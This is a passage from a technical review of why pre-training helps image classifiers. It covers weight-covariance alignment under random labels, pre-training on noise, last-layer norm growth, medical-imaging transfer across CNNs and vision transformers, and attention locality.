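Every possible training run therefore has an equally likely mirror image in which $w_1$ has the opposite sign. Averaged over all runs, $\mathbb E[w_1w_2]$ must equal $-\mathbb E[w_1w_2]$, so it is zero, and

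$$\Sigma_w=\begin{pmatrix}\tau_1^2&0\\0&\tau_2^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights have the same axes as the data. If the two data variances were equal, rotating the inputs would also change nothing, so $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ would have to be equal. The full proof applies this reasoning to every rotation and reflection that leaves $\Sigma_x$ unchanged.

The argument generally does not hold for real labels. For example, if a label depended on whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same sign, flipping the sign of one of them would change the task.

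Maennel and colleagues write that the proof also covers other optimisers, including Adam. This seems to be wrong for Adam in its usual form, which scales each weight's step separately and so treats the individual pixel values as special directions. They trained their own networks using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, for which the proof holds.

### Alignment in real images

Photographs violate the assumptions. Their pixel values are not normally distributed, and a CNN's patches overlap. The researchers therefore measured how far a trained network was from alignment, using

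$$\sum_i\left(\sqrt{(v_i^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_w v_i)\,(v_i^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_w^{-1}v_i)}-1\right)$$

where the $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of the image patches, each of length 1. The sum is zero if they are all eigenvectors of $\Sigma_w$ and positive otherwise. In a two-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it stayed very small compared with the score for a random set of axes. The same was true with real labels. Their explanation is that a 3-by-3 patch contains almost no information about what the whole image shows, so even real labels are nearly random from the first layer's point of view.

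Alignment is a property of many filters together and is hard to see in a single filter, so the team pooled the first-layer filters of 70 networks trained on random labels. The main eigenvectors of the pooled filters looked like those of the image patches, or like mixtures of two patch eigenvectors with similar variance.

The proposition fixes the directions but not how widely the weights spread along each one. Maennel and colleagues describe the spread by a function $f$ that takes the data's standard deviation along an axis, $\sigma_i$, to that of the weights:

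$$\tau_i=f(\sigma_i)=\sqrt{v_i^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_w v_i}$$

In the two-value example, $f(2)$ and $f(1)$ are enough to write down $\Sigma_w$. In the experiments, $f$ usually rose and then fell, but sometimes it only rose or only fell.

The paper explains this shape informally. Directions with more variance produce larger gradients, so the weights grow faster along them. But if the strongest direction also had the largest weights, it would drown out the others, and training seems to compensate for this. The curve was smooth for artificial, normally distributed data and bumpier for real images, mostly because of correlations between neighbouring patches. Swapping patches between images to destroy those correlations made the curve nearly the same as for the artificial data.

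### Sampling the filters instead of training them

If covariance is what transfers, random filters with the same covariance as the pre-trained ones should work as well. Maennel and colleagues tested this in a CNN with one convolutional layer of 64 filters and one hidden dense layer. They pre-trained it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and estimated the covariance of its filters. Then they drew new filters from a normal distribution with mean zero and that covariance, and gave the rest of the network ordinary random weights.

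The network with sampled filters learned 10,000 new images as fast as one that kept the pre-trained filters, and their curves, each averaged over 12 runs, were almost indistinguishable. Both networks had the same weight norm as one trained from scratch, so the match is good evidence that the individual filters did not matter.

A 3-by-3 filter over three colours has 27 weights, so its covariance matrix contains 378 separate numbers. Statistics-matched initialisation keeps only a mean and a variance. It replaces the whole covariance matrix with that single variance, so the weights it draws have no preferred directions.

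### Computing filters from the images

If the axes come from the images, one could compute them directly, without pre-training. The team did this for a CNN with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each. For the first layer, they used the 16 patch eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as filters, with strengths that roughly followed the shape of $f$. They then passed the images through this layer, computed the covariance of its outputs, and used it to build the second layer's filters in the same way. They repeated this for the third layer.

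The table gives the test accuracy of these networks after training on 20,000 images with real labels. For comparison, it includes networks with the same number of layers transferred from random-label pre-training.

| Convolutional layers initialised | Computed from images, 100 steps | Computed from images, 1,000 steps | Random-label pre-training, 100 steps | Random-label pre-training, 1,000 steps |
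|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| First | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| First two | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

After 100 steps, a little more than one pass through the images, the computed filters gave essentially the whole benefit of pre-training. Even in this small network, most of the speed gain came from the second and third layers rather than the first.

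The match is less close later in training. After 1,000 steps, the network with three pre-trained layers had a training accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the one with three computed layers. Random-label pre-training evidently provided something the computed filters lacked, which helped the network fit its training images but barely affected test accuracy.

The choice of eigenvectors mattered much more than their exact strengths. When all three layers used the 16 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, at equal strength, test accuracy after 100 steps was 0.43. Using the 16 with the smallest eigenvalues, also at equal strength, gave 0.15, far worse than ordinary random weights.

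Part of this difference could be an effect of scale, even though the filters had equal norms. The variance of a filter's responses is proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the data along the filter's direction. Based on the eigenvalues for 5-by-5 patches, a filter along the first direction would respond about 11 times as strongly as one of equal norm along the twelfth. These small CNNs had no normalisation to reduce this gap, and larger responses can also speed up training.

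### How late layers can hide the gain

Pre-training on random labels sometimes slowed later training. Maennel and colleagues saw this with VGG16 when they used 50 random classes instead of five and initialized the weights at a slightly larger scale.

They blame late-layer units that became too specialised during pre-training, responding to fewer and fewer images. When the task changed, many of these units stopped responding almost at once and did not recover. A unit that sets negative values to zero passes back no gradient while its output is zero, so if it outputs zero for every image, further training can't reactivate it. This leaves the network with less usable capacity for the new task.

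The effect was strongest in the later layers. In a small CNN, pre-training was harmful when the dense layer had 64 units, but widening the layer to as many as 1,024 reduced the harm. Yosinski and colleagues found that late features were more specific to the classes in the source data. Here the late layers specialised even though the labels were random.

A network can therefore gain from its early layers and lose from its late ones, so an overall result near zero does not rule out a useful early-layer effect. This makes the ImageNet results in the paper's appendix harder to interpret. Every ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet photographs with random labels trained faster afterwards, but the team had not rescaled these networks. VGG16 gave mixed results. In the ImageNet experiments with the smaller target datasets, only ResNet-18 gained. The evidence for a gain that weight scale does not explain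 therefore comes mostly from CIFAR-10.

### Pre-training on random pixels

In all these experiments, the images for pre-training and for later training came from the same dataset. Yu and Guth dropped this condition. They used a CNN with six convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer, and their target task was always to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images. Training accuracy on this task follows an S-shaped curve, so they measured speed by the epoch at which accuracy rose fastest.

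After a warm-up of about five epochs, each extra epoch of pre-training on random labels shortened training on the target task by about one epoch. This was true when the target task used new random labels for the same images, and roughly true when the images were also new.

They then pre-trained on images in which every pixel had an independent random colour. A few epochs of this sped up training on the target task considerably, but with more pre-training the benefit levelled off and then declined slightly. For part of this range, an epoch on noise saved more than one epoch on the target task.

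The gain depended on keeping the labels consistent. When Yu and Guth drew new labels for the same CIFAR-10 images after every epoch, the pre-trained network learned the target task more slowly than one trained from scratch. But when they drew new noise images every epoch, some of the gain remained. The network saw each of these images only once and its accuracy never rose above chance, so a network can benefit from pre-training even if it fails to memorise anything.

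### The size of the last layer

To find which weights produced the gain, Yu and Guth kept one type of weight from the pre-trained network and reset the others to their starting values. They then repeated the test after shrinking the kept weights back to their original norm.

| Weights kept | Growth in norm, random labels | Growth in norm, random pixels | Speed gain when kept alone | Speed gain after rescaling |
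|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | ×1.05 | ×1.01 | Very little | – |
| Convolutional layers | ×1.14 | ×1.19 | Substantial | Almost unchanged for random labels, smaller for random pixels |
| Last layer | ×23.70 | ×14.40 | Substantial | None |

The last layer grew 23.7-fold during 45 epochs of training on random labels. This growth explained its whole contribution, and nothing it had learned about particular images or labels helped.

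Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, give a mechanism for such an effect. Consider a network with one hidden unit, $f(x)=a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the unit's nonlinear function. Then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}=a\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$$

so the step that training takes in $w$ is proportional to $a$. If $a$ starts very small, the first layer hardly learns. Any small dataset contains accidental correlations between inputs and labels, even random labels, and these are enough to make $a$ grow. Once it has grown, the first layer can learn the real task faster.

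Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial problems, such as finding which six of 20 binary inputs determine a label. Training first on a small dataset sped up learning about as much with random labels as with correct ones. Choosing better starting scales for the layers could remove this advantage entirely. These results support treating weight norm as a confounder in any transfer experiment, but they fit less well with Yu and Guth's ever-changing noise images, which have no fixed accidental correlations for the network to learn.

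The 23.7-fold figure has limited relevance to ImageNet pre-training because fine-tuning normally discards the old classifier, along with any benefit from its size. Yu and Guth's full pre-trained network kept its last layer, but Maennel and colleagues replaced theirs, so last-layer growth cannot explain their 2020 results. Growth in other layers could still contribute to ordinary fine-tuning, particularly in networks without batch normalisation.

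### Two kinds of evidence for covariance

The convolutional layers had barely grown, so their contribution needed a different explanation. Yu and Guth wrote each layer's table of weights, with one row for each of its $n$ filters, as $W=USV^{\mathsf T}$. The covariance (without subtracting the mean) is then

$$C=\frac1n W^{\mathsf T}W=V\,\frac{S^2}{n}\,V^{\mathsf T}$$

which depends on $S$ and $V$ but not on $U$. They could therefore keep the covariance and reset everything else, or the reverse.

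Changing one layer alters the signals that reach the next, so they also rotated each later layer to match its new inputs. This method comes from *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023). For one family of CNNs with fixed spatial filters, Guth and colleagues drew new weights at random using the covariances of trained networks' weights. If the networks were wide enough, the resampled networks classified CIFAR-10 about as well as the originals.

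Yu and Guth found that keeping the covariance preserved part of the speed gain, while keeping only $U$ preserved none of it. During roughly the first 10 epochs of pre-training, the covariance alone worked better than the complete convolutional weights, but its benefit then levelled off while that of the complete weights kept growing. The same pattern appeared with random pixels. Some of what transfers therefore lies in how the individual filters combine their directions, and nobody has yet identified that part.

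These results support one half of the 2020 explanation, that covariance accounts for part of the gain. They come from a deeper network with batch normalisation after every convolutional layer. The normalisation weakens the objection that aligned filters help only by producing larger signals.

The claim that the useful covariance comes from the images does not hold for random pixels. Images made of independent pixels vary almost equally in every direction, so $\Sigma_x$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Under Proposition 1, the first-layer weights would then have no preferred direction either. Yu and Guth conclude that covariance alignment cannot account for every case of transfer, and note that Maennel and colleagues had assumed the same image distribution before and after transfer.

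The two findings may be compatible if deeper layers receive structured input even when the images are noise, though neither study tested this explanation. A CNN's patches overlap and its units never output negative values, so first-layer responses are correlated whatever the image. Second-layer weights could adapt to these correlations, some of which would also be present for photographs. The useful covariance would then come partly from the network's design.

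Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026), in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, found something similar with a different method. Before ordinary training, they adjusted a shallow network until its responses resembled those of a deeper network with random weights. This raised ImageNet accuracy by up to about four points. Accuracy still improved when they used only Gaussian noise as input for the adjustment, so a network's starting point can evidently be improved without labels, learned features or the statistics of real images.

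The two accounts probably describe different parts of the gain. Maennel and colleagues' sampled filters show that matching the data's axes is enough to explain the first layer's contribution in a small CNN when the source and target images are alike. The gain from noise shows that a network can also become easier to train for reasons unrelated to any image. When training is faster after pre-training, researchers can separate these two effects only if they control for both.

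### Shuffled pixels again

Covariance alignment explains rather little of the pre-training gain on fully shuffled target images, even though it looks like a natural way to define the "low-level statistics" to which Neyshabur and colleagues attributed that gain.

Take a single colour channel, and suppose each image has its own random shuffle. Each pixel value is then its image's average brightness plus a deviation that has no connection with its position. Across many images, the covariance of a patch is approximately

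$$\Sigma\approx s^2I+b\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$$

where $s^2$ is the average variance of pixels within an image, $b$ is the variance of average brightness between images, and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. In a patch of $k$ pixels, the direction in which all pixels brighten together has variance $s^2+kb$. Every other direction has variance $s^2$.

Natural patches, like shuffled ones, vary most in overall brightness, so pre-trained weights could still match the shuffled images in this direction. They could also match the images' colours, as long as shuffling keeps each pixel's three colour values together. But natural images vary much more along smooth gradients than along fine checkerboards, and shuffling makes the variance in these directions equal. Most of what the first layer could have learned from the covariance of photographs is then irrelevant to the shuffled images.

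The results also count against this explanation. When Neyshabur and colleagues let values move between colour channels as well, the weights could match only overall brightness, yet the relative accuracy gain rose on all three image sets.

The noise experiments suggest a more likely cause, at least for the speed gain. On the most scrambled images, the networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained were probably memorising. Yu and Guth showed that pre-training can speed up memorisation even when the two sets of images have almost nothing in common. But they did the reverse, pre-training on noise and then training on photographs, and they didn't measure test accuracy. The direct test would be to fine-tune networks on shuffled pixels, starting some from ImageNet weights with their norms restored and others from random weights with the same covariance.

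### What random labels cannot stand in for

Almost all of this evidence concerns training speed. Yu and Guth studied one seven-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 and measured only how fast it memorised. Maennel and colleagues saw lower final accuracy in VGG16 but set it aside.

*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (Luo and Shen, 2026) reports one of the few results on accuracy. Luo and Shen trained a randomly initialized transformer with GPT-2's architecture on small ImageNet images with random labels, then trained a simple classifier on its outputs. The random-label stage raised test accuracy from 62.7% to 74.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.0% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100.

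This suggests that random labels can make a network's features more informative as well as easier to train. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because in another comparison in the paper, CIFAR-100 accuracy without a random-label stage is 17.4%. Luo and Shen also restate the alignment result for transformers, but they trained with Adam, so the symmetry argument does not strictly apply to their network.

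Real labels also produce a different kind of weight covariance than random labels do. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth and colleagues found that the weight covariances of networks trained on real labels were approximately low-rank, meaning the weights were concentrated in a few directions. They could estimate these directions fairly well from the covariance of each layer's inputs, which fits the idea that image statistics enter the weights during ordinary training too. But in experiments reported in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), inner layers had much higher rank after training on random labels than on true ones. Training on random labels may therefore approximate what the first layer learns from ImageNet's photographs much better than what the deeper layers learn from its classes.

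## Five medical datasets and four architectures: when features matter more than statistics

The evidence for weight statistics comes mostly from CNNs and, in medical imaging, from large datasets. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, also tested smaller datasets and vision transformers. In 19 of their 20 pairings of network and dataset, statistics-matched initialisation recovered less than 40% of the gain from pre-training, and in ten it recovered none. They conclude that pre-training works mainly through feature reuse, and that the earlier studies had found an exception.

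The evidence that features matter is strong, especially for transformers. The paper's explanation of why earlier studies disagreed is less well supported, partly because its largest datasets were also the ones least like ImageNet.

### Five datasets and a distance from ImageNet

| Dataset | Images | Task | Score | FID from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS 2019 | 3,662 | Grade diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs | Kappa | 160 |
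| CBIS-DDSM | 10,239 | Detect masses in mammograms | AUC | 155 |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 | Sort skin lesions into nine diagnoses | Recall | 141 |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Label chest X-rays with 14 kinds of observation | AUC | 181 |
| PatchCamelyon | 327,680 | Recognise cancer in stained lymph-node tissue | AUC | 202 |

The kappa score measures how far the network's grades agree with the correct ones beyond what chance would produce, and it penalises a mistake more heavily the further it is from the correct grade. Recall is the proportion of cases with a given diagnosis that the network finds. A perfect network scores 1 on all three measures.

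Neyshabur and colleagues had ranked their targets by eye. Matsoukas and colleagues instead used Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers normally use to judge image generators. As *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) explains, one passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, records 2,048 responses per image from a late layer, and fits a normal distribution to each set. If the source images have mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$, and the target images have $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$, then

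$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_s\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. With a single response instead of 2,048, this would be $(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2$, so FID grows when the average responses differ and when their spreads differ.

FID is a rough measure of domain distance. Inception-v3 learned its features by classifying ImageNet photographs, so it may not respond to details that matter in a mammogram. FID also comes out too high when there are few images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and got an FID of about 8.1 with 10,000 images, when it should be almost zero. The covariance matrix of Inception-v3's 2,048 responses has about 2.1 million distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from the 3,662 images in APTOS. *HistoFID* (2026) deals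 with this bias by matching sample sizes. If Matsoukas and colleagues used every image, the distances for their smallest datasets are probably somewhat too high.

### Four networks and three starting points

The researchers chose two transformers and two CNNs with 22 to 29 million weights each, so that size would not explain the differences between them. They ranked the models by inductive bias, meaning the assumptions about images built into a network's design. DeiT-S has the fewest, because it is close to a plain vision transformer and any patch can influence any other from the first block. Swin-T compares patches within local windows and merges them in deeper layers, which makes it more like a CNN. The two CNNs are ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which applies filters of several sizes in parallel.

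Each network started from ImageNet weights, random weights matching each pre-trained layer's mean and variance, or ordinary random weights. The team ran every combination five times. After searching for good learning rates, they used 0.0003 for ordinary random weights and 0.0001 for the other two.

As before, the share of the gain that scale alone recovers is the gain from matched statistics divided by the gain from ImageNet weights. DeiT-S on APTOS scored 0.684 from random weights, 0.721 from matched statistics and 0.894 from ImageNet weights, so the share is $0.037/0.210\approx18\%$. The next table gives the gain from ImageNet weights for each pairing of architecture and dataset, with the share in brackets. "None" means matched statistics did no better than ordinary random weights.

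| Network | APTOS | DDSM | ISIC | CheXpert | PatchCamelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 0.210 (18%) | 0.042 (none) | 0.248 (13%) | 0.052 (none) | 0.041 (none) |
| Swin-T | 0.217 (15%) | 0.063 (3%) | 0.236 (24%) | 0.025 (20%) | 0.032 (38%) |
| Inception-v3 | 0.038 (none) | 0.016 (none) | 0.090 (none) | 0.003 (none) | 0.002 (none) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.043 (7%) | 0.038 (37%) | 0.131 (none) | 0.004 (none) | 0.012 (92%) |

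ResNet-50 on ISIC gives the clearest evidence that features matter in a CNN. It scored 0.664 from random weights, 0.635 with matched statistics and 0.795 with the ImageNet weights. Copying only the scale of the weights made the network worse, so scale cannot explain the 0.131 gain over random weights.

On PatchCamelyon, the same network scored 0.948 from random weights, 0.959 with matched statistics and 0.960 from pre-trained weights, so matched statistics recovered about 92% of the gain from pre-training. But that gain is only 0.012, and repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.008 from random weights and 0.006 from pre-trained ones. Chance alone would typically make a single run from each starting point differ by almost as much as the gain.

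Matsoukas and colleagues write that, for CNNs on the two large datasets, weight statistics account for most of the small benefit of pre-training. Only one of the four pairings of CNN and dataset fits that description. In the other three, matched statistics added nothing and pre-training added 0.004 or less, so there was hardly any gain to explain.

Matched statistics did especially badly in Inception-v3, where they lowered the score on four datasets and left it unchanged on the fifth. The learning rate may be partly responsible, because matched weights are also random and might have done better with the higher rate that suited ordinary random weights. If so, the table understates the benefit of matching statistics, though a different learning rate would have to make an enormous difference to close the gap for DeiT-S on APTOS.

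The paper also reports a strong correlation between the gain from pre-training and the evidence for feature reuse, which it measures by how far random weights with matched statistics score below ImageNet weights. This correlation adds less than it seems to, because the matched weights often scored about the same as ordinary random weights, which makes the two quantities nearly identical.

### Transformers start behind and finish ahead

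Trained from random weights, both transformers did much worse than the CNNs on the small datasets. On APTOS they scored 0.684 and 0.689, compared with 0.835 for Inception-v3 and 0.845 for ResNet-50. With pre-training, Swin-T had the best score on all five datasets. Pre-training on ImageNet therefore more than made up for what the transformers lacked by design.

Other studies also find that transformers depend heavily on pre-training. Isztl and colleagues saw large gains from it on a dataset of more than 140,000 retinal photographs, so the effect is not limited to small datasets. In *IViT* (2026), a transformer for recognising skin disease levelled off at about 94% accuracy when training started from ImageNet weights and about 66% when it started from random ones.

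The results support a difference between transformers and CNNs better than they support the paper's claim that the gain shrinks steadily as inductive bias increases. ResNet-50, which the researchers rank as having the strongest bias, gained more than Inception-v3 on every dataset, and Swin-T gained more than DeiT-S on two of the five.

Even that difference may be smaller than it looks on CheXpert, because Ke and colleagues found that these two CNNs were unusual in not benefiting from pre-training on these X-rays. MobileNetV2 gained 0.040 in their tests, so comparing it with DeiT-S, which gained 0.052, would have shown a smaller difference.

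Network size mattered less in these experiments. The team tried three sizes each of DeiT and ResNet and found that the larger versions gained slightly more from pre-training, with the same pattern across layers. Ke and colleagues had found that smaller networks gained more, but they compared networks across many CNN families instead of within one.

### Pre-trained weights up to a chosen block

To find out which layers the gain came from, Matsoukas and colleagues copied the ImageNet weights up to block $n$, gave the layers above it random weights with matched statistics, and trained the whole network. DeiT-S had 14 parts that could be copied in turn: the layer that converts patches into vectors, 12 transformer blocks and a final normalisation layer. Raghu and colleagues had done a similar experiment on ResNet-50, but with ordinary random weights above the boundary. With matched statistics,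 every layer starts at the pre-trained scale, so any further gain must come from something else in the copied weights.

Copying the early blocks of DeiT-S raised the score sharply on all five datasets, and copying the later blocks added little. In the CNNs, each part of the network added a modest, roughly equal amount on the smaller datasets, while copying any of them made almost no difference on CheXpert and PatchCamelyon. Swin-T behaved like DeiT-S on small datasets and on those most like ImageNet, and like a CNN on the large ones.

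Training speed followed a similar pattern. In the transformers, copying the first half of the network gave most of the speed gain, while in the CNNs the gain grew steadily as more layers were copied. Raghu and colleagues had found that the first layer of ResNet-50 saved the most training steps, but they measured speed differently. They counted the steps to a fixed AUC, while Matsoukas and colleagues counted the steps to each network's own best validation score.

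The team always added layers from the input upwards, and never tried the late layers alone. If $v(n)$ is the score with the first $n$ blocks copied, block $n$ gets credit for

$$v(n)-v(n-1)$$

which depends on the blocks already in place. Suppose that copying either the early or the late half of a network would raise its score by 0.1, and that copying both would raise it by no more than that. This experiment would then credit the early half with the whole 0.1 and the late half with nothing.

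The depth experiment shows that once a transformer has its early ImageNet blocks, the later ones add little. It would be difficult to test the late blocks fairly without the early ones, because their input would come from random blocks and be quite unlike what they had learned to process. The late blocks could still matter, since transformers pre-trained on strings of symbols seem to benefit through their later layers.

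### Learning to look nearby

A likely reason for the importance of DeiT's early blocks is that they contain local attention, which a plain transformer has to learn. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ when it mixes information from the image, and let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between them. With $N$ patches, the mean attended distance is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

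and it is small when patches draw mostly on their neighbours. After fine-tuning from matched statistics, DeiT-S still attended across the whole image at every depth. With early blocks from ImageNet, those blocks combined local and wide attention. Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that the medical datasets are too small for a transformer to learn this mixture from them. CNNs don't have this problem, because a small filter looks only at neighbouring pixels.

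Georgiou and colleagues found related evidence in transformers that generate medical scans. A simple classifier could identify 19 kinds of pathology from the responses inside their smallest network about equally well whether the network had started from ImageNet weights or random ones, although the pre-trained network generated much better scans (an FID of 36.48 against 55.50). They then measured how much more alike the responses were for nearby patches than for distant ones. Across 12 networks, this difference had an absolute correlation of 0.85 with scan quality, and it predicted about two-thirds of the gain from pre-training. The benefit of pre-training thus seems to have more to do with how the network organises space than with recognising what the image shows.

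Local attention can also come from a formula. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, noticed that pairs of weight matrices in pre-trained transformers are related in a simple way. A transformer scores how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$ by computing $x_iW_QW_K^{\mathsf T}x_j^{\mathsf T}$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the patches, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned. In networks trained on ImageNet, the product of the two matrices often has large positive values along its diagonal. They therefore built random weights for which

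$$W_QW_K^{\mathsf T}\approx\alpha Z+\beta I$$

where $Z$ is random noise, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Each patch description includes a list of numbers $p_i$ that encodes its position. If the rest of the description is random with $d$ entries, the expected score between two different patches is

$$\beta\,p_i\cdot p_j$$

and a patch's score with itself is higher by $\beta d$. Neighbouring patches have similar position codes, so they get higher scores before the network has seen any image.

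Trockman and Kolter set a second pair of matrices in a similar way, but with a negative diagonal. With this initialization, a small transformer reached 91.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.74% from ordinary random weights. Copying the attention weights and position codes from a network trained on ImageNet gave 91.15%. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) reports a formula that works better than theirs on a different transformer.

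Initializing with matched statistics, as in the medical experiments, could not have had this effect, because it samples $W_Q$ and $W_K$ independently and so destroys any relationship between them. Some of what Matsoukas and colleagues count as feature reuse in transformers may therefore be a fairly simple property of the weights that a mean and a variance don't capture. How much is uncertain, because Trockman and Kolter did not test medical images and compared their formula only with copied attention layers, not with a fully pre-trained network.

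### Nearest neighbours and layer resets

Matsoukas and colleagues also tested how useful the responses at each depth were for diagnosis. For each test image, they found the 200 training images with the most similar responses at a given layer and predicted the diagnosis from those images' labels. This requires no further training, so it shows how well the layer already separates the classes.

Predictions from DeiT-S improved rapidly through the early blocks and then levelled off, while those from ResNet-50 kept improving up to the last layer. When only some of DeiT's blocks had ImageNet pre-trained weights, the improvement tended to stop near the first block without them. Early transformer blocks evidently do more than detect edges, since their features already separate diagnoses about as well as those of later blocks.

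The researchers then reset fine-tuned networks to their starting weights, one layer at a time. Networks that had started from ImageNet weights generally lost less performance than those that had started from matched statistics. The difference was smallest for ResNet-50 on CheXpert and PatchCamelyon, where pre-training had helped least. In partly pre-trained transformers, performance often fell most when the reset layer was at the boundary between copied and random weights.

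In the similar tests on drawings and X-rays, the network's design alone might have explained the tolerance. Comparing two starting points within one architecture makes that explanation less likely. However, the transformers' first layer, which converts patches into numbers, changed substantially, even though reuse is supposed to be strongest in the earliest layers.

A network can also benefit from ImageNet pre-training without staying similar to the pre-trained network. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on several medical datasets. On APTOS it reached 83.9% accuracy with ImageNet pre-training and 72.7% without. They measured similarity to the pre-trained network 20 times for each dataset and found it lowest on ISIC 2018, an earlier collection of skin lesions, where CKA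 was generally below 0.4. This is unexpected, because skin lesions were the images closest to ImageNet by FID and should have needed the least change in features. The learning rate was six times the one Matsoukas and colleagues used for fine-tuning, which may have caused some of the change.

### Five blocks instead of twelve

If DeiT's later blocks add little, removing them should do little harm. Matsoukas and colleagues kept the first five of its 12 transformer blocks, with their ImageNet weights, and fine-tuned the result. On APTOS, CheXpert and PatchCamelyon, the shorter network's average scores matched the full model's to three decimal places. It scored 0.002 higher on DDSM and 0.012 lower on ISIC, where its runs had a standard deviation of 0.016. It needs about half the memory and computation.

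This fits the idea that the early blocks provide most of the benefit, but CNNs can also perform well without their late layers. Peng, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification*, removed the layers above various depths from pre-trained networks and fine-tuned the rest. On 4,724 chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, the best shortened ResNet-50 had about a quarter of the full network's weights and an AUC of 0.861, compared with 0.849 for the full network. The difference in AUC is no larger than the variation between runs, so it shows only that the shorter network was about as good. Shortening another CNN, DenseNet-201, cut its weights from 18.2 million to 1.5 million, while its AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.866. Ke and colleagues also removed final blocks from four CNNs, which made them 3.25 times as parameter-efficient on average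 without a significant loss of performance.

These results complicate the claim that CNNs reuse features throughout the network. In the depth experiment, CNNs on small datasets did worse when their late layers had matched random weights than when they had ImageNet weights. The late ImageNet features may be useful, or random late layers may be hard to train on a few thousand images, in which case removing them would work as well as pre-training them. Peng and colleagues found that the responses in ResNet-50's last block changed so much during fine-tuning that they were barely more similar to the original responses than random ones would be. Comparing networks with the same late layers removed or randomised, on the same datasets, would show which explanation is right.

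### How exceptional the earlier results were

Matsoukas et al. say that their findings do not contradict those of Raghu et al. and Neyshabur et al. By their account, the earlier studies used CNNs on large datasets very different from ImageNet, where pre-training helps little and weight statistics explain most of the benefit.

This doesn't fully describe either study. Neyshabur and colleagues used only 50,000 of the chest X-rays, and also ran tests on photographs and drawings. Raghu and colleagues based their case for weight statistics mainly on training speed, whereas the 2022 table lists final scores. They did find that statistics were important for accuracy when there was little data. Matched statistics recovered about 73% of ResNet-50's gain on their 10,000 retinal images, but only 7% on APTOS, a smaller set of retinal photographs.

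The results may differ because the two groups trained their baselines differently. Raghu and colleagues used standard training settings, while Matsoukas and colleagues gave ordinary random weights their own, higher learning rate. Tuning can compensate for a poor initial scale, which leaves less for matched statistics to improve. If this is right, how much weight statistics matter depends at least as much on how well researchers tune the random baseline as on dataset size.

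The 2022 results also cannot separate the effect of dataset size from that of domain distance, because the larger datasets are also farther from ImageNet. The three smaller datasets have FIDs of 141 to 160, and the two large ones have 181 and 202. If FID overstates the distance of the smallest datasets, the real gap between the two groups is even wider. A smaller gain on CheXpert than on ISIC could therefore be due to CheXpert having nine times as many images, looking less like ImageNet, or involving a different task.

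The gains are also hard to compare across datasets because the metrics differ. The largest are on APTOS and ISIC, the only datasets that the team did not score by AUC. On the three scored by AUC, DeiT-S gained 0.042, 0.052 and 0.041, with no decline by size or distance. ResNet-50 gained 0.038 on DDSM but only 0.004 and 0.012 on the two large datasets. The evidence in the table that gains depend on size or distance is therefore clearer for CNNs than for transformers.

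Experiments that shrink a single dataset give better evidence about the effect of dataset size. Pre-training improved ResNet-50 by 2.4 points on 5,000 retinal images, but by 0.3 points on the full collection. Georgiou and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a transformer that generates scans. The advantage from pre-training shrank from 30.0 to 19.0 FID points as they added training data. With only a quarter of their 530,534 scans, the transformer failed to converge from random weights, while the pre-trained version did better than the randomly initialised one trained on the full set. They roughly extrapolate that training from scratch would need about ten times as many scans to match the pre-trained network.

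The comparison by Neyshabur and colleagues, in which photographs gained most from pre-training, is still the closest to a controlled test of domain distance. Their photographs, clipart and doodles had the same classes and number of training images, so neither can explain the differences in gain among those three.

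## Changing the pre-training photographs: number, classes and source

The medical experiments varied the network and the target images but always used weights pre-trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Changing those photographs is another way to find out where the benefit comes from. If a network gains mainly from general features or image statistics, using fewer photographs or merging classes should reduce the benefit only slightly. If it gains from features of particular objects, the benefit should depend on which objects the photographs show.

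Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, found that most changes to the pre-training photographs did little harm. Later studies found the same when the target dataset was large. The source of the photographs matters much more when there are only a few target images per class.

### Fewer photographs and coarser labels

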